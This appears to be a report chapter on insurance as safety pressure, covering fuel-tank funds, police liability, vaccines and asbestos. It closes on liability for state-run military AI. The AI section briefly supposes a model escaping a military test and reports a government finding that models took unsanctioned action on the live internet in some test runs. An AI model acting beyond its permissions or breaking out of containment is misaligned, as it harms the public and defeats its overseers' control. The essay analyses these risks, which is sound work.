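Insurers were offering to restore cover at much higher prices, according to the broker Aon, cited in Captive International's *Insurers cancel war-risk cover as war rages across Persian Gulf* (2026), so "withdrawal" is a slightly misleading word. Skuld, another of the mutuals, let its customers buy the cover back from 9 March, according to its *General notice of cancellation in respect of certain war risks* (2026). Before the war, insuring a ship through the Strait of Hormuz cost about 0.25 per cent of its value. Recamara (2026), in *War-risk insurance braces for prolonged elevated premiums as Hormuz ceasefire buckles*, reported a peak of 10 per cent and a range of 3 to 8 per cent in June. For a tanker worth $100 million, the price of insuring one voyage rose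 from $250,000 to as much as $10 million.

Traffic through the strait fell by about 95 per cent, but the premiums were probably not the main cause. Rahul Kapoor, head of shipping at S&P Global Energy, attributed the fall to the danger to crews, cargo and ships. Underwriters still gave safety advice, and after attacks in July some told shipowners to pause voyages, according to Claims Journal's *Sources* (2026). In September, Sellers (2026) reported in *Marine insurers count $2bn bill* that the market had kept selling cover even as losses reached $2 billion. Underwriters faced another total loss in October.

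Governments often take on war risk when private cover becomes scarce or too expensive. In 1914 Britain agreed to reinsure 80 per cent of the war risk on ships insured through the shipowners' mutuals, and the United States opened its own war-risk bureau. According to a 1958 GAO decision, shipbuilders could get war-risk insurance mainly from the government. After the September 11 attacks, insurers cut airlines' war cover at a week's notice, and the US government insured American airlines until 2014. By June 2026 the United States had a $40 billion reinsurance facility for the Gulf, backed by Chubb, AIG and Berkshire Hathaway.

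State war-risk insurance usually exists to keep ships and aircraft moving. That can be good policy, because a country gains more from an oil delivery than the shipowner does. But if the state charges less than private underwriters would, it also weakens the incentive to stay away. The government selling the insurance may also be fighting in the war, and its military decisions affect the danger far more than a shipowner's precautions do.

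Cyberattacks make it harder to say what counts as war. NotPetya, the 2017 malware that American and British officials attributed to the Russian military, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion on property policies that covered damage to its computers. Its insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for hostile or warlike action by a government. A New Jersey court ruled for Merck in a decision that became public in January 2022, reasoning that the wording had long referred to traditional warfare and that the insurers had not changed it although cyberattacks by states were well known. An appeals court agreed in 2023, and Merck settled with the remaining insurers in January 2024, before the state's highest court heard the case.

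In response, Lloyd's has required since March 2023 that its insurers' standalone cyber policies exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. Foreign states are also largely immune from lawsuits in American courts, so a company that suffers such an attack may be unable to recover its losses from either an insurer or the attacking state. Even when insurers did pay for NotPetya losses, the state that released the malware paid no premium and faced no claim.

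## What happened to safety when governments took over the risk?

Governments seldom hand a risk to private insurers, or take one back, in a way that lets researchers measure the effect on accidents. Michigan did so in 1995, when it closed a public fund that paid for leaks from underground fuel tanks and left the owners to buy private insurance. Neighboring Illinois and Indiana kept their funds. Comparing the three states is the closest thing to an experiment on how private insurance affects accidents. However, most of the tanks belonged to petrol stations and other private businesses, so the comparison is about private owners with public cover, not how carefully a state runs its own operations.

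### Leaking fuel tanks

Petrol that escapes from a rusty tank can spread into drinking water. In the early 1990s cleaning up a small leak typically cost between $60,000 and $100,000, and a large leak could easily cost more than a small station would ever earn. In 1988 the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required owners to prove they could pay for a cleanup, either with at least $1 million of insurance or by joining a state fund with similar cover. Station owners complained that private insurance was scarce and expensive, so many states set up subsidised funds. Owners typically paid these funds $100 a year per tank, whether the tank was new fibreglass or bare steel that had been rusting for decades. A fuel tax of about one cent a gallon covered the rest of the funds' costs.

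Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, compared leaks in the three states from 1990 to 2003. Owners had to meet federal safety standards to qualify for a state fund, but states seldom enforced this by refusing to pay. William Foskett, an EPA official, told the researchers that owners and legislators saw payment as an entitlement, and that refusing it would delay the cleanup. "Assured financing for cleanups is a higher goal than bringing non-compliers to justice," Foskett wrote. Rejecting a careless owner is much harder for a state than for a private insurer, because the state may have to clean up the site anyway.

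Claims soon exhausted the underground storage tank funds in Michigan and Illinois. Michigan sold about $215 million in bonds, but a backlog of claims used up the money, according to the Michigan Legislature's *Underground Storage Tanks* (2015). The state stopped taking claims on 29 June 1995. Illinois raised its fuel tax by 0.8 cents a gallon and kept its fund running.

Michigan's tank owners now faced insurance prices that depended on risk. In 2004 the insurer Zurich charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. An earlier leak raised the price by 10 to 20 per cent. In 1997 one insurer refused to cover a typical 1975 system with bare steel tanks and no protection against rust.

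Suppose a station has three single-walled tanks that are 25 years old. At Zurich's prices it pays about $4,100 a year, and new tanks would reduce that to about $850. Yin and colleagues estimate that replacing the tanks a year earlier costs the owner about $2,700, mostly because the money is tied up sooner. The owner therefore gains by replacing them now. Under the state fund the owner would pay about $300 with old or new tanks, so waiting would save money.

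Before 1995, the subsidised fund was cheaper than private insurance for everyone, so almost every owner used it, careful or not. All of Michigan's owners then lost it at the same time, which largely removes the problem of adverse selection. Improving tank safety did not prompt the switch either, since forecasters expected more than 3,000 further claims by the end of 1998.

The table shows the average number of leaks per year for every 100 sites. It leaves out 1995 because the switch came in the middle of that year.

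| | 1990–1994 | 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

All three states improved, partly because federal rules gave owners until the end of 1998 to upgrade or close old tanks. But Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 sites than Illinois's did. Yin and colleagues calculate that this prevented about 3,200 leaks over eight years and saved about $400 million in cleanup costs.

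These totals may overstate the effect of the switch, because Michigan began with older tanks and more leaks and so had more room to improve. But the effect is still large. If Michigan's rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached 3.50. The actual rate was 27 per cent lower, which works out at roughly 2,000 fewer leaks over the eight years. Michigan's rate was also higher than Illinois's in every year up to 1995 and lower in most years afterwards.

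### Hidden leaks and closed stations

Private insurance gives tank owners a new reason to hide a leak, because reporting one raises their premium. Michigan's figures could therefore have improved without the tanks becoming safer, just as claims fell in some workers' compensation systems without work becoming safer.

Yin and colleagues think owners are unlikely to have hidden leaks. Federal law set a penalty of $11,000 a day for failing to report one. Buyers usually test a site before buying it, and state rules require an inspection whenever an owner removes a tank. An owner who conceals a leak from an insurer can also lose the policy. These are good reasons to report leaks, but the researchers had no direct count of hidden leaks and could not rule them out.

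The fund's closing date may also have raised Michigan's figures before the switch. Owners who suspected an old leak had good reason to find it while the fund would still pay, which would have left fewer old leaks to discover afterwards. Leaving out 1995 removes some of any such rush, but not the part that began after 1993, when lawmakers first set an end date for claims.

The evidence about tanks is harder to explain in either of these ways. Among stations that stayed open throughout, the number of tanks in service fell by 16 per cent in Michigan and hardly changed in Illinois and Indiana. The number of tanks more than 20 years old stayed level in Michigan but rose by 31 per cent in Illinois and 15 per cent in Indiana. Station owners in Michigan were getting rid of old tanks faster, as the premiums encouraged them to.

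Stations closed at almost the same rate everywhere, which matters for the comparison because a closed station rarely leaks. Between 1990 and 2003 the share still operating fell by 56 percentage points in Michigan and 57 in Illinois. But the stations that closed in Michigan had leaked almost twice as often as those that closed in Illinois. About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from the closure of leak-prone stations, and the other half from fewer leaks at stations that stayed open. The Texas oil bonds similarly drove out many of the worst producers, though the surviving large firms in Texas hardly changed.

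In an article for the Cato Institute, the researchers said they believed private insurance had caused the difference, but they wanted others to check the result in the nine states that later closed their own funds. The study also cannot separate the effect of having a private insurer from the effect of the prices it charged, because Michigan's tank owners got both at once. A public fund that charged more for old tanks might have achieved much of the same improvement.

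### Why Michigan went back to a public fund

In December 2014 Michigan created a new public fund for tank leaks. An owner must now pay the first $50,000 of each claim, but an owner with fewer than eight tanks can reduce this to $15,000 by paying $500 a year per tank. The deductible gives owners a reason to prevent leaks, although the fee is the same for an old tank as for a new one.

Private insurance left some gaps. The EPA reports that some owners of tanks at least 30 years old have trouble finding or renewing cover, and that small owners struggle most. Many state officials worry about paying for leaks from uninsured tanks. EPA (2011) had examined whether private policies gave the financial protection the agency intended, and identified several areas of concern. The study covered 25 policies from 12 insurers, according to EHS Daily Advisor (2012). Refusing to insure an old tank helps if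 the owner then digs it up, but if the owner goes out of business and leaves it in the ground, the state still pays.

Michigan kept collecting its fuel fee after the first fund closed, and an advisory board found that since 2005 the state had used $850 million of it for purposes outside the original programme.

### Police departments with an insurer

Police forces are a closer comparison with a state's own conduct, because officers are public employees and American cities almost always pay when someone wins a lawsuit against an officer. Rappaport (2017), in *How Private Insurers Regulate Public Police*, argues that the companies insuring those cities regulate their police. In a summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2016), Rappaport notes that the policies often cover punitive damages and deliberate acts such as assault. That creates a serious risk of moral hazard, and insurers respond by trying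 to prevent claims.

Some of the methods police insurers use resemble those of boiler and fire insurers. Rappaport found a pamphlet from the insurer Travelers on how to conduct a strip search, according to Overlawyered (2016), a legal blog. Some insurers also train officers or review incidents after police have used force. Joanna Schwartz, a law professor at UCLA, says insurers are relatively free from the political pressures of police reform. An insurer can make stricter rules on force a condition of cover, while a mayor who demands them may lose the police union's support.

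An insurer's refusal to provide coverage can also close a police department. In 2010 the small city of Maywood, California, lost its insurance, disbanded its police force and paid the county sheriff to patrol instead. Maywood could do this because another public body was ready to take over.

Rappaport's evidence is qualitative. It shows that insurers try to change police practice and that some departments comply, but it does not measure how much misconduct insurers prevent. Many small departments receive no misconduct claims (An, *Liability Insurance For Police May Benefit Citizens*). An insurer can learn little from such a department's record, so it has to rely on general advice and what it has learned elsewhere. Insurers are probably best placed to deal with excessive force, because the injury is usually obvious and the claim arrives soon. A wrongful conviction may take decades to come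 to light, long after the insurer has set its prices.

### Vallejo changes its insurance

Clark (2026), in *Municipal Liability Insurance as Police Oversight*, tried to measure the effect in Vallejo, another Californian city. For more than three decades, Vallejo belonged to a pool of local governments that shared the cost of claims. Members paid according to the size of their payroll, so a city with a violent police force paid the same rate as a city with a careful one. In 2017, settlements over Vallejo's police accounted for more than 28 per cent of the pool's total payouts.

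The pool then decided to raise the amount Vallejo had to pay on each claim from $500,000 to $2.5 million. Vallejo left the pool in July 2018 and bought cover on the insurance market through another public body, with a $2 million deductible. Its yearly payment rose from about $392,000 to $853,000 and reached $2.4 million by 2023–24. The city also hired a risk manager and moved responsibility for risk out of the city attorney's office.

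Clark compared the number of violent crimes that Vallejo's police solved each month with a prediction built from the records of 893 other Californian agencies. From about the eighth month after the switch, they solved roughly 30 more a month than predicted, an increase nearly as large as their earlier average of 34. Clark repeated the calculation for 248 agencies that had not changed their insurance, and only one showed a larger increase. Complaints from the public fell from 34 in 2018 to 11 in 2019, while the department's own investigations of officers rose from 6 to 12.

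The timing suggests that something changed in the department, but the link to insurance is less certain. In the year before the switch, Vallejo's police had been solving about 11 fewer crimes a month than predicted. Clark argues that this makes the estimate conservative, but a department at an unusually low point may recover whoever insures it. Reported violent crime was also above its predicted level in some later months, which would give the police more crimes to solve. In the twelfth month it was about 26 crimes above, although the margin of error was wide.

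Solving crimes is also different from avoiding the misconduct that the insurer pays for. Clark had no comparable monthly figures on misconduct, and the fall in complaints covers only two years. Vallejo's police remained controversial afterwards.

Even if the switch did improve policing, the new insurer may not have been the main cause. The switch also made the city responsible for four times as much of each claim, and the pressure may have come mainly from paying its own losses. A city without any insurance would feel that pressure too.

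### Cities and counties that pay for themselves

Large American cities tend to insure themselves, though some buy reinsurance for very large judgments, according to the LPE Project, a network of legal scholars. Among mid-sized cities, about 30 per cent buy policies directly and others use insurance pools. Chicago is one of the large cities without ordinary police liability insurance.

Clark cites records collected by the *Washington Post* showing that 19 cities paid at least $398 million in police misconduct settlements in 2019. That total does not show that self-insured forces behave worse, because big cities have more officers, more crime and more lawyers. A fair comparison would need similar cities that insure themselves for different reasons, or a group of cities that changed how they insure themselves on different dates. Nobody appears to have published one, so the effect of self-insurance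 on police misconduct remains largely unknown.

A self-insured city can still employ people to reduce its risks. Lannon and colleagues, lawyers for the city of Palm Bay in Florida, suggest methods such as bonuses for accident-free work, discipline for risky behavior and the closure of dangerous programmes. They strongly recommend that the city attorney's office run this work, arguing that only lawyers can evaluate lawsuits. Vallejo moved the work away from its city attorney's office. An attorney's office knows a lot about claims, but its main duty is to defend the city after an accident, and it may be reluctant to record weaknesses that a plaintiff could later use.

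Some governments lose outside cover without wanting to. The Washington State Association of Counties' *Under Pressure* (2026) reports that the counties in one risk pool had to pay the first $100,000 of each claim in 2018 and the first $4 million in 2026. Private premiums for the pool's members rose by more than 380 per cent over those years, and some county functions could not be insured at any price. The association has a reason to stress the burden, because it wants the state to limit lawsuits against counties. It blames court decisions and new laws more than careless management.

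Its strongest point is that state law requires counties to provide many of their riskiest services. A petrol station can close when nobody will insure it, but a county cannot stop running its jail. If an insurer refuses coverage, the danger remains and the county carries the risk alone, with no outside underwriter to inspect the jail.

### Publicly owned power and water utilities

Regulators could in principle do much of an underwriter's work if they treated public bodies as strictly as private firms. In *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared public and private organisations, including power plants and water utilities, that must obey the same two American laws, the Clean Air Act and the Safe Drinking Water Act. The publicly owned ones broke the rules significantly more often, and regulators were less likely to penalise them when they did.

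Konisky and Teodoro explain this through politics. A private utility that needs a new filter can borrow the money and try to recover the cost from its customers. A city's water department may need elected officials to approve higher water bills, which voters dislike. It can also ask those officials to lobby the regulator, and they are often more effective than a company would be. Fines also work less well on cities, because a fine on a private company reduces its owners' profits, while a fine on a city's water department comes from its customers or taxpayers, who may be the people drinking the water.

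Some of the gap may have causes other than ownership, because towns sometimes run old or unprofitable systems that no company would want. But a regulator that goes easy on public bodies may also record fewer of their violations, which would make the true gap larger than the measured one.

The comparison is stronger evidence of weak regulation than of the effect of lacking an insurer. Breaking a drinking water rule often injures nobody who could sue, so a liability insurer would have little reason to care about many of these violations, even at a private utility. The result still matters for uninsured governments because they depend more heavily on regulators. In these cases, one level of government was usually enforcing rules against another. A national government that polices its own agencies is even less independent of them.

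### The swine flu vaccine

In 1976 a new strain of flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one of them. Scientists feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, and President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. The manufacturers' insurers examined the risk and refused to cover the vaccine. The manufacturers would not supply it without liability protection, so the American government took over the risk.

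In August Congress made the United States the defendant in vaccine injury claims in place of the manufacturers, though the government could recover the money from a manufacturer that had been negligent. Vaccinations began in October. By December more than 40 million people had received the vaccine, and doctors were reporting cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The government stopped the programme that month. Later research put the risk at roughly one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated. The feared pandemic never came, and the government paid compensation for years.

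The insurers refused mainly because they feared lawsuits, not because they had seen a danger that the government ignored. Among tens of millions of vaccinated people, many would fall ill by coincidence within weeks of the injection, and some would sue. Defending those cases would be expensive even if the vaccine was perfectly safe. The government could therefore have learned little from the refusal about Guillain-Barré syndrome or how to prevent it.

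Government doctors detected the problem with the vaccine within about ten weeks because public health officials were watching for side effects. Their reports showed the danger, much as the insurer's claims files had shown the dangers of anaesthesia at Harvard. The manufacturers also still had some reason to be careful, because they could be liable for negligence.

A private underwriter might have helped most with the decision to vaccinate so early. Some scientists suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the disease spread. An insurer would probably have charged far less to cover that plan, because nobody would have been injected unless an outbreak made the benefit much greater. Congress took on the liability without such prices to compare. But if the pandemic had arrived, waiting for insurers' approval could have led to many deaths. Immunity from lawsuits does not explain what happened,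 because Congress had expressly allowed people to sue. The case is therefore an unusually clear example of a government replacing an underwriter, although a single programme cannot show whether an insurer would have decided better.

### Asbestos in the Navy's shipyards

Asbestos victims, by contrast, had great difficulty making the government pay. George Barnes worked as a shipfitter at the Long Beach Naval Shipyard in California from 1967 to 1992 and developed terminal lung cancer. According to Olson's *Dangerous When in Power*, a San Francisco jury awarded Barnes and his wife $10.3 million and divided the blame.

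| Party | Share of the blame | Share of the $10.3m |
|---|---|---|
| US Navy | 55% | $5.7m |
| Other companies not at the trial | 25% | $2.6m |
| Thorpe Insulation | 15% | $1.5m |
| Barnes | 5% | $0.5m |

The Navy owed nothing under the verdict, and Olson attributes this to sovereign immunity. The government's civilian employees can still generally get workers' compensation, which federal law gives them instead of a right to sue. Thorpe Insulation was the only defendant to go to trial, and a lawyer for Barnes doubted that it could pay even its 15 per cent.

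The Navy had known of the danger for decades. In 1939 its Surgeon General described asbestosis, a lung disease caused by breathing in the dust, in a report on the New York Navy Yard. In 1941 senior officers refused a proposal to have an outside inspector look for health hazards there. Commander C. S. Stephenson explained in a letter that March that an inspection might cause unrest among the workers. Stephenson added that none of the Navy's foundries would "pass the necessary inspection to obtain workers' compensation insurance", and doubted that state health officials would tolerate the foundries if they surveyed them.

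The letter is rare direct evidence of what an organisation can do without an insurer. A private foundry that failed an insurer's inspection would have had to improve or find another way to cover its injured workers, whereas the Navy could keep the inspector out. But the Navy kept out the state's health officials for the same reason, so the letter is equally good evidence of what an organisation can do without a regulator. The country was also preparing for war and building ships as fast as it could, and its leaders might have accepted the danger even if an insurer had quoted them a price.

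Private industry did not do much better. Insurers recognised early in the twentieth century that making asbestos products was among the most unhealthy kinds of work, yet Olson accepts that some private firms in the 1950s were more careless than the science justified. Those firms could buy insurance and had to provide workers' compensation. Insurers evidently did not do enough to make them careful, perhaps because asbestos diseases appear so long after exposure that a claim might reach a different insurer.

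The contrast is sharper in later decades, once victims had begun to sue the companies that supplied asbestos. According to Olson, suppliers were rushing to leave the business, and one manufacturer offered to remake its product without asbestos. Pentagon officials refused the offer and would not consider substitutes. Olson is a critic of product liability lawsuits and gives no details of the offer, so the officials may have had technical reasons to refuse. If his account is right, it suggests that the Pentagon's immunity from lawsuits mattered more than its lack of an insurer, because the threat of paying damages was enough to change the manufacturer's mind.

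## What safety pressure is lost when a state carries the risk of its AI programme?

The American military increasingly relies on AI from private companies, under largely secret terms. In May 2026 the Defense Department signed contracts with seven suppliers, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, for an internal portal that more than 1.3 million of its staff had adopted, according to SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026).

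Nobody has measured how having an insurer affects the safety of a government's AI, so the answer is mostly inferred from the law on government contractors, a few published contract documents and evidence from other industries.

### Who owes the money?

A state can buy AI from a company that stays liable for its own mistakes. It can also indemnify the company, meaning it promises to pay the company's liabilities. Or it can run the programme itself, which leaves victims with no company to sue.

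The Pentagon's known deals with AI companies are purchases. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of documents that the news site obtained by suing the government. In July 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each agreed to build prototypes, for purposes from logistics to "warfighting", under a contract worth up to $200 million. The article mentions no clause on liability, indemnity or insurance. The contracts may still contain one, because the government blacked out many passages, including the whole "System Oversight" section of an amendment to OpenAI's contract.

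The standard federal contract rules probably don't fill the gap. Anthropic's 2025 award was an "other transaction" agreement, which falls outside those rules, and reporting suggests the other deals do too (Tillipman 2026, *Military AI Policy by Contract*). The two sides in such an agreement have only the remedies they negotiate.

American military agencies can already promise to cover a contractor's losses from unusually hazardous work, under Public Law 85-804 of 1958. The Price-Anderson Act indemnifies contractors at the Energy Department's nuclear sites. No AI company is publicly known to have such an indemnity. Some may soon ask for one, because the Supreme Court's April ruling for the soldier Winston Hencely made military contractors easier to sue. David Panzer, a lawyer who represents contractors, told Bloomberg Law that they may want indemnity from the government.

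Under the Pentagon's deals, companies build the models, but the military runs them on its own classified networks and decides what to use them for. The military is therefore already close to carrying all the risk of accidents that come from how it uses a model. A state that trained its own frontier model would also carry the risk of accidents during training and testing.

### When a liable company might not pay

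Even when a government buys its AI from a company, the company may escape liability for what the government told it to do. In the leading case, a Marine helicopter crashed into water and the pilot drowned behind a hatch that opened outwards, as the government's specifications required. In 1988 the US Supreme Court created a defense for manufacturers that follow such specifications, reasoning that a lawsuit against the manufacturer would challenge a government decision for which the government itself could not be sued.

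To use this defense, a company must show that the government approved reasonably precise specifications, that the equipment met them, and that it warned the government of dangers only it knew about, according to *Has the law of products liability kept up* (Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts, 2025). The last condition gives the company good reason to disclose dangers it knows about, but less reason to look for others.

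The Hencely ruling limited the defense to cases where the government directed the very thing the victim complains of. *Immunities and Defenses for Government Contractors* (2026), a law firm's guide, concludes that the more discretion a contractor has, the weaker its defense. Courts also disagree about whether the defense covers services as well as equipment.

Applying these rules to AI takes some guesswork. Suppose a company's model escapes from a test the company is running for the military and damages a hospital's computers. The government did not ask for that, so the company would probably be liable if it had been careless. Suppose instead that the military orders a version that no longer refuses a certain kind of request, and the model helps to misidentify a warehouse as a weapons store. The company could argue that it had followed orders, and the government would probably be immune because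 the decision involved discretion and the harm came from combat. If both defences succeeded, nobody would owe the victims anything, and no insurer would have had a reason to ask about the change beforehand.

The second case is plausible. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts within 180 days, and to use models without supplier policies that might limit lawful military uses. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that one document sought "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the department replied that the document was a draft and that the final contract has no such provision. A general demand for fewer refusals may also be too vague to count as a precise specification, which would leave the company exposed to liability.

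Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security told Eastland that it is legally unsettled whether users share responsibility for what they instruct a model to do. If they do, a government agency with immunity may not pay its share of the damages, just as the Navy did not pay its 55 per cent after the asbestos verdict.

### Which of an insurer's tools survive?

The table shows how the tools that insurers use on ordinary customers apply to each arrangement, assuming that the company in the first column has liability insurance.

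| Insurer's tool | State buys from a liable company | Company has a state indemnity | State runs the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price that rises with danger | Survives | Survives only for losses below the indemnity | Lost |
| Inspection | Survives if the insurer may see the work | Survives if a private insurer still covers part of the loss | Officials inspect their own side's work |
| Refusal | Survives, but the state can change supplier | Weak, because the company can work without private cover | Lost |
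| Safety conditions | Survive unless the contract forbids them | The state can attach its own | The state writes its own |
| Deductible | The company pays the first part | Depends on the indemnity | The agency may pay nothing |
| Lessons from claims | Survive for public work, doubtful for secret work | The state holds the records | The state holds the records and can classify them |

A government indemnity need not remove all the safety pressure that insurers apply. Under the 1957 version of the Price-Anderson Act, the government paid only for losses above $60 million of private insurance, so underwriters still had money at stake. If a state promised to pay from the first dollar, no underwriter would assess the risk unless the state hired one.

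An insurer's safety conditions could conflict with a government contract even under an ordinary purchase. Suppose an insurer covers an AI company only if the company's agents refuse to change power grid settings without a person's approval. A military customer that rejects any supplier restriction beyond the law would not accept that condition, and the company would have to choose between its insurance and its customer. The same conflict could spread to civilian agencies. Tillipman reports that a draft procurement clause from the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, would bar AI systems from refusing requests because of a supplier's own policies.

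The US administration faced something like a test of refusal in February 2026, when Anthropic would not drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The administration labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours. A federal judge overturned the ban on Anthropic in August. The episode suggests that a state with several suppliers can get round one that refuses, though the comparison with insurers is loose, because Anthropic objected to particular uses and an insurer would object to the chance of a loss.

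Toh and Mullins (2026) write in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that by late October the Pentagon was still struggling to remove Anthropic's model Claude from critical systems, and that it was unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. If only one company can do the job, its insurer could have real influence over a state.

### The worked example with a government in charge

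Suppose a state runs a programme with the same danger as the plant in the original example, a 0.1 per cent chance each year of a $50 billion accident, and can halve that chance for $5 million a year. A decision-maker will take the precaution only if they count at least $10 billion of the damage, because cutting the chance of a $10 billion loss by 0.05 percentage points is worth $5 million.

| Who decides | Loss they count | Yearly value of the precaution | Do they take it? |
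|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who counts all the damage | $50bn | $25m | Yes |
| A government, if half the damage is at home | $25bn | $12.5m | Yes |
| A government, if a tenth of the damage is at home | $5bn | $2.5m | No |
| An agency whose budget bears none of the damage | none | none | Not for financial reasons |
| An uninsured company with $1bn of assets | $1bn | $0.5m | No |
| The same company with a $20bn policy | $21bn | $10.5m | Yes |

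The government in the second row of the table has a stronger incentive to take the precaution than any of the companies, even the one with a huge policy. But an American agency would have a weaker incentive than the government as a whole, because it would pay for the precaution itself while most of the savings would go to the Judgment Fund.

A government may give very little weight to harm abroad. The Federal Tort Claims Act does not cover claims that arise in a foreign country, and foreigners cannot vote out the officials responsible. A government may still fear retaliation or want to keep its allies, but the table leaves those reasons out. They are strongest when the victims live in a powerful country.

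Suppliers and their insurers may also learn nothing from harm abroad. After an American air strike killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war with Iran, a journalist asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used the company's tools in the strike. Amodei did not know, The Intercept reports. Insurers learn from claims, but a supplier that cannot find out how its customer used a model has no record to give them.

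The example also helps explain why an annual bill matters. A company with the $20 billion policy would see the saving from the precaution in every budget, whereas a state that carries the risk itself would see no cost in 999 years out of 1,000.

### How much is there to lose?

At present, a state that replaces a developer's insurance loses very little safety pressure, because frontier companies mostly carry their own risk already. OpenAI's reported cover would repay at most 3 per cent of the cost of the precaution in the example.

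A future insurance scheme could give AI developers good reason to inspect one another, as reactor owners do. According to CSIS, Trout and colleagues' report on insuring AI agents sketches about $500 million of private cover for each developer, with an industry-funded pool in the low tens of billions above it. If the pool held $20 billion, the precaution would save its members about $10 million a year between them. If a state then took over one member and left the pool, the others would owe nothing for that programme's accidents, so they would lose their reason to inspect it and probably their right to do so.

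Less safety pressure would be lost if the state kept buying commercial models. When a company sells the same model to banks and to the army, fixing a flaw for one customer fixes it for the other, so an insurer that covered the company's civilian business would indirectly protect the army too. That protection shrinks as the military version diverges from the commercial one, for example if the army uses a model that nobody else can buy. An indemnity for military work alone would therefore harm safety less than a separate state programme.

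No scheme of this kind exists yet, and insurers may never offer the billions in cover it needs. Michigan's fuel-tank owners reduced leaks after losing public cover, but tanks leak often enough for insurers to price the risk. The same may not hold for a rare AI catastrophe, so the safety pressure lost in future could be large or close to nothing.

### Why a state might take more care than a company

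A national government can almost always pay the damages it owes, so the main reason for making companies insure does not apply to it. It also has reasons to prevent losses that nobody could claim for, such as human extinction, because its leaders want the country to survive. A company's executives want to survive too, but they have no duty to protect a population.

A state can also stop a dangerous activity everywhere at once, while an insurer can only cancel a policy. CSIS notes that the Trump administration has used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. In 1976 the US government ended swine flu vaccinations within weeks of the first reports of harm. A state can also test models without any prospect of an insurance claim. In August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned action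 on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs.

Public pressure can also work. After OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal, hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and many users boycotted OpenAI. Within days OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published new contract language against domestic surveillance. Tillipman reasonably thinks a public backlash is a poor way to write military policy, but this one got a response sooner than most insurance renewals would have.

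These are good reasons to expect a state to care more than an uninsured company about the total loss, but weaker reasons to expect it to take a particular precaution against a rare disaster. In the example, the chance of the accident during a four-year term is about 0.4 per cent without the precaution and 0.2 per cent with it. A leader who skips it will almost certainly leave office before anything goes wrong, and voters will never learn about the extra risk. The evidence that regulators went easier on publicly owned utilities than on private ones also suggests that governments do not enforce rules strictly against themselves.

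Trout's paper on nuclear insurance also argues that government agencies do not face market discipline or seek a profit, and that they have fewer resources than insurers would. The claim about resources may not hold for the Pentagon, which has far more money than any underwriter but may not spend it on checking itself. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, an article on the Pentagon's AI strategy, argues that the department is gaining powers to waive its rules while retirements, buyouts and job cuts shrink the staff who would have to use those powers wisely.

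### War

Private insurers usually exclude war, so a state at war loses little by lacking them, even though that is when a military programme is most dangerous. The lack of insurers matters more in peacetime, when the military trains people and tests systems near the public and an insurer might agree to cover the work.

War also makes it harder to halt the use of an AI system. According to the *Washington Post*, as cited by Tillipman, commanders depended so much on Claude during the Iran campaign that, if Anthropic had told them to stop using it, the administration would have used government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready. Less than two weeks earlier, the administration had ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. A government can order agencies to stop or continue using a system, but in wartime it has strong reasons to keep a useful one running.

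### Secrecy

Outsiders can restrain a state only if they know what it is doing. The Brennan Center, an American legal research institute, finds that even the most basic information about military AI systems is often hidden from Congress and the public. According to the journalist Jack Poulson, the Pentagon's preferred agreements for AI do not have to appear on the government's public spending website. Even some safety work is secret. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms on secret safety measures* (Tucker, 2026) reported that lawmakers criticised the administration's approach as "ad-hoc".

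Secrecy would also hamper an insurer. Anthropic restricts access to its Mythos model because the model is good at finding software flaws, and the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded that such restrictions leave underwriters to "price uncertainty rather than risk". A classified model would be even harder to judge. An underwriter with a security clearance could examine it, but the insurer would have to trust one person's verdict because it could not show the evidence to its reinsurers.

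The Pentagon's 2025 contracts required each developer to provide "risk forecasting" about its own technology. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, calls this a conflict of interest. A developer that underestimated the danger might win the next contract, while an underwriter that did so would lose money. The developers' forecasts are still useful because they know their models better than anyone else, but a second opinion from someone who would lose money by underestimating the danger would be more useful.

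### Rivalry

In his January memo, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means getting a model to do what its users and developers intend. The statement might be right for some systems and badly wrong for others, and it doesn't include a price for either risk.

Suppose the $5 million precaution would also delay the programme by a month each year, and the programme's leaders think a month's lead over a rival country is worth $100 million. The precaution then appears to cost $105 million, far more than the $25 million of damage it prevents. The decision depends almost entirely on the value the leaders put on the lead, the figure that rivalry is most likely to inflate.

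An underwriter would gain nothing from the state's lead over a rival, so it would quote the same premium whether or not a rival existed. The state's leaders could still decide that speed was worth the danger, and they are entitled to make that choice, but they would have to weigh the lead against a premium set by someone outside the race. Losing that outside figure is probably the most important consequence of a state carrying the risk alone, at least for a programme that a private insurer could examine.

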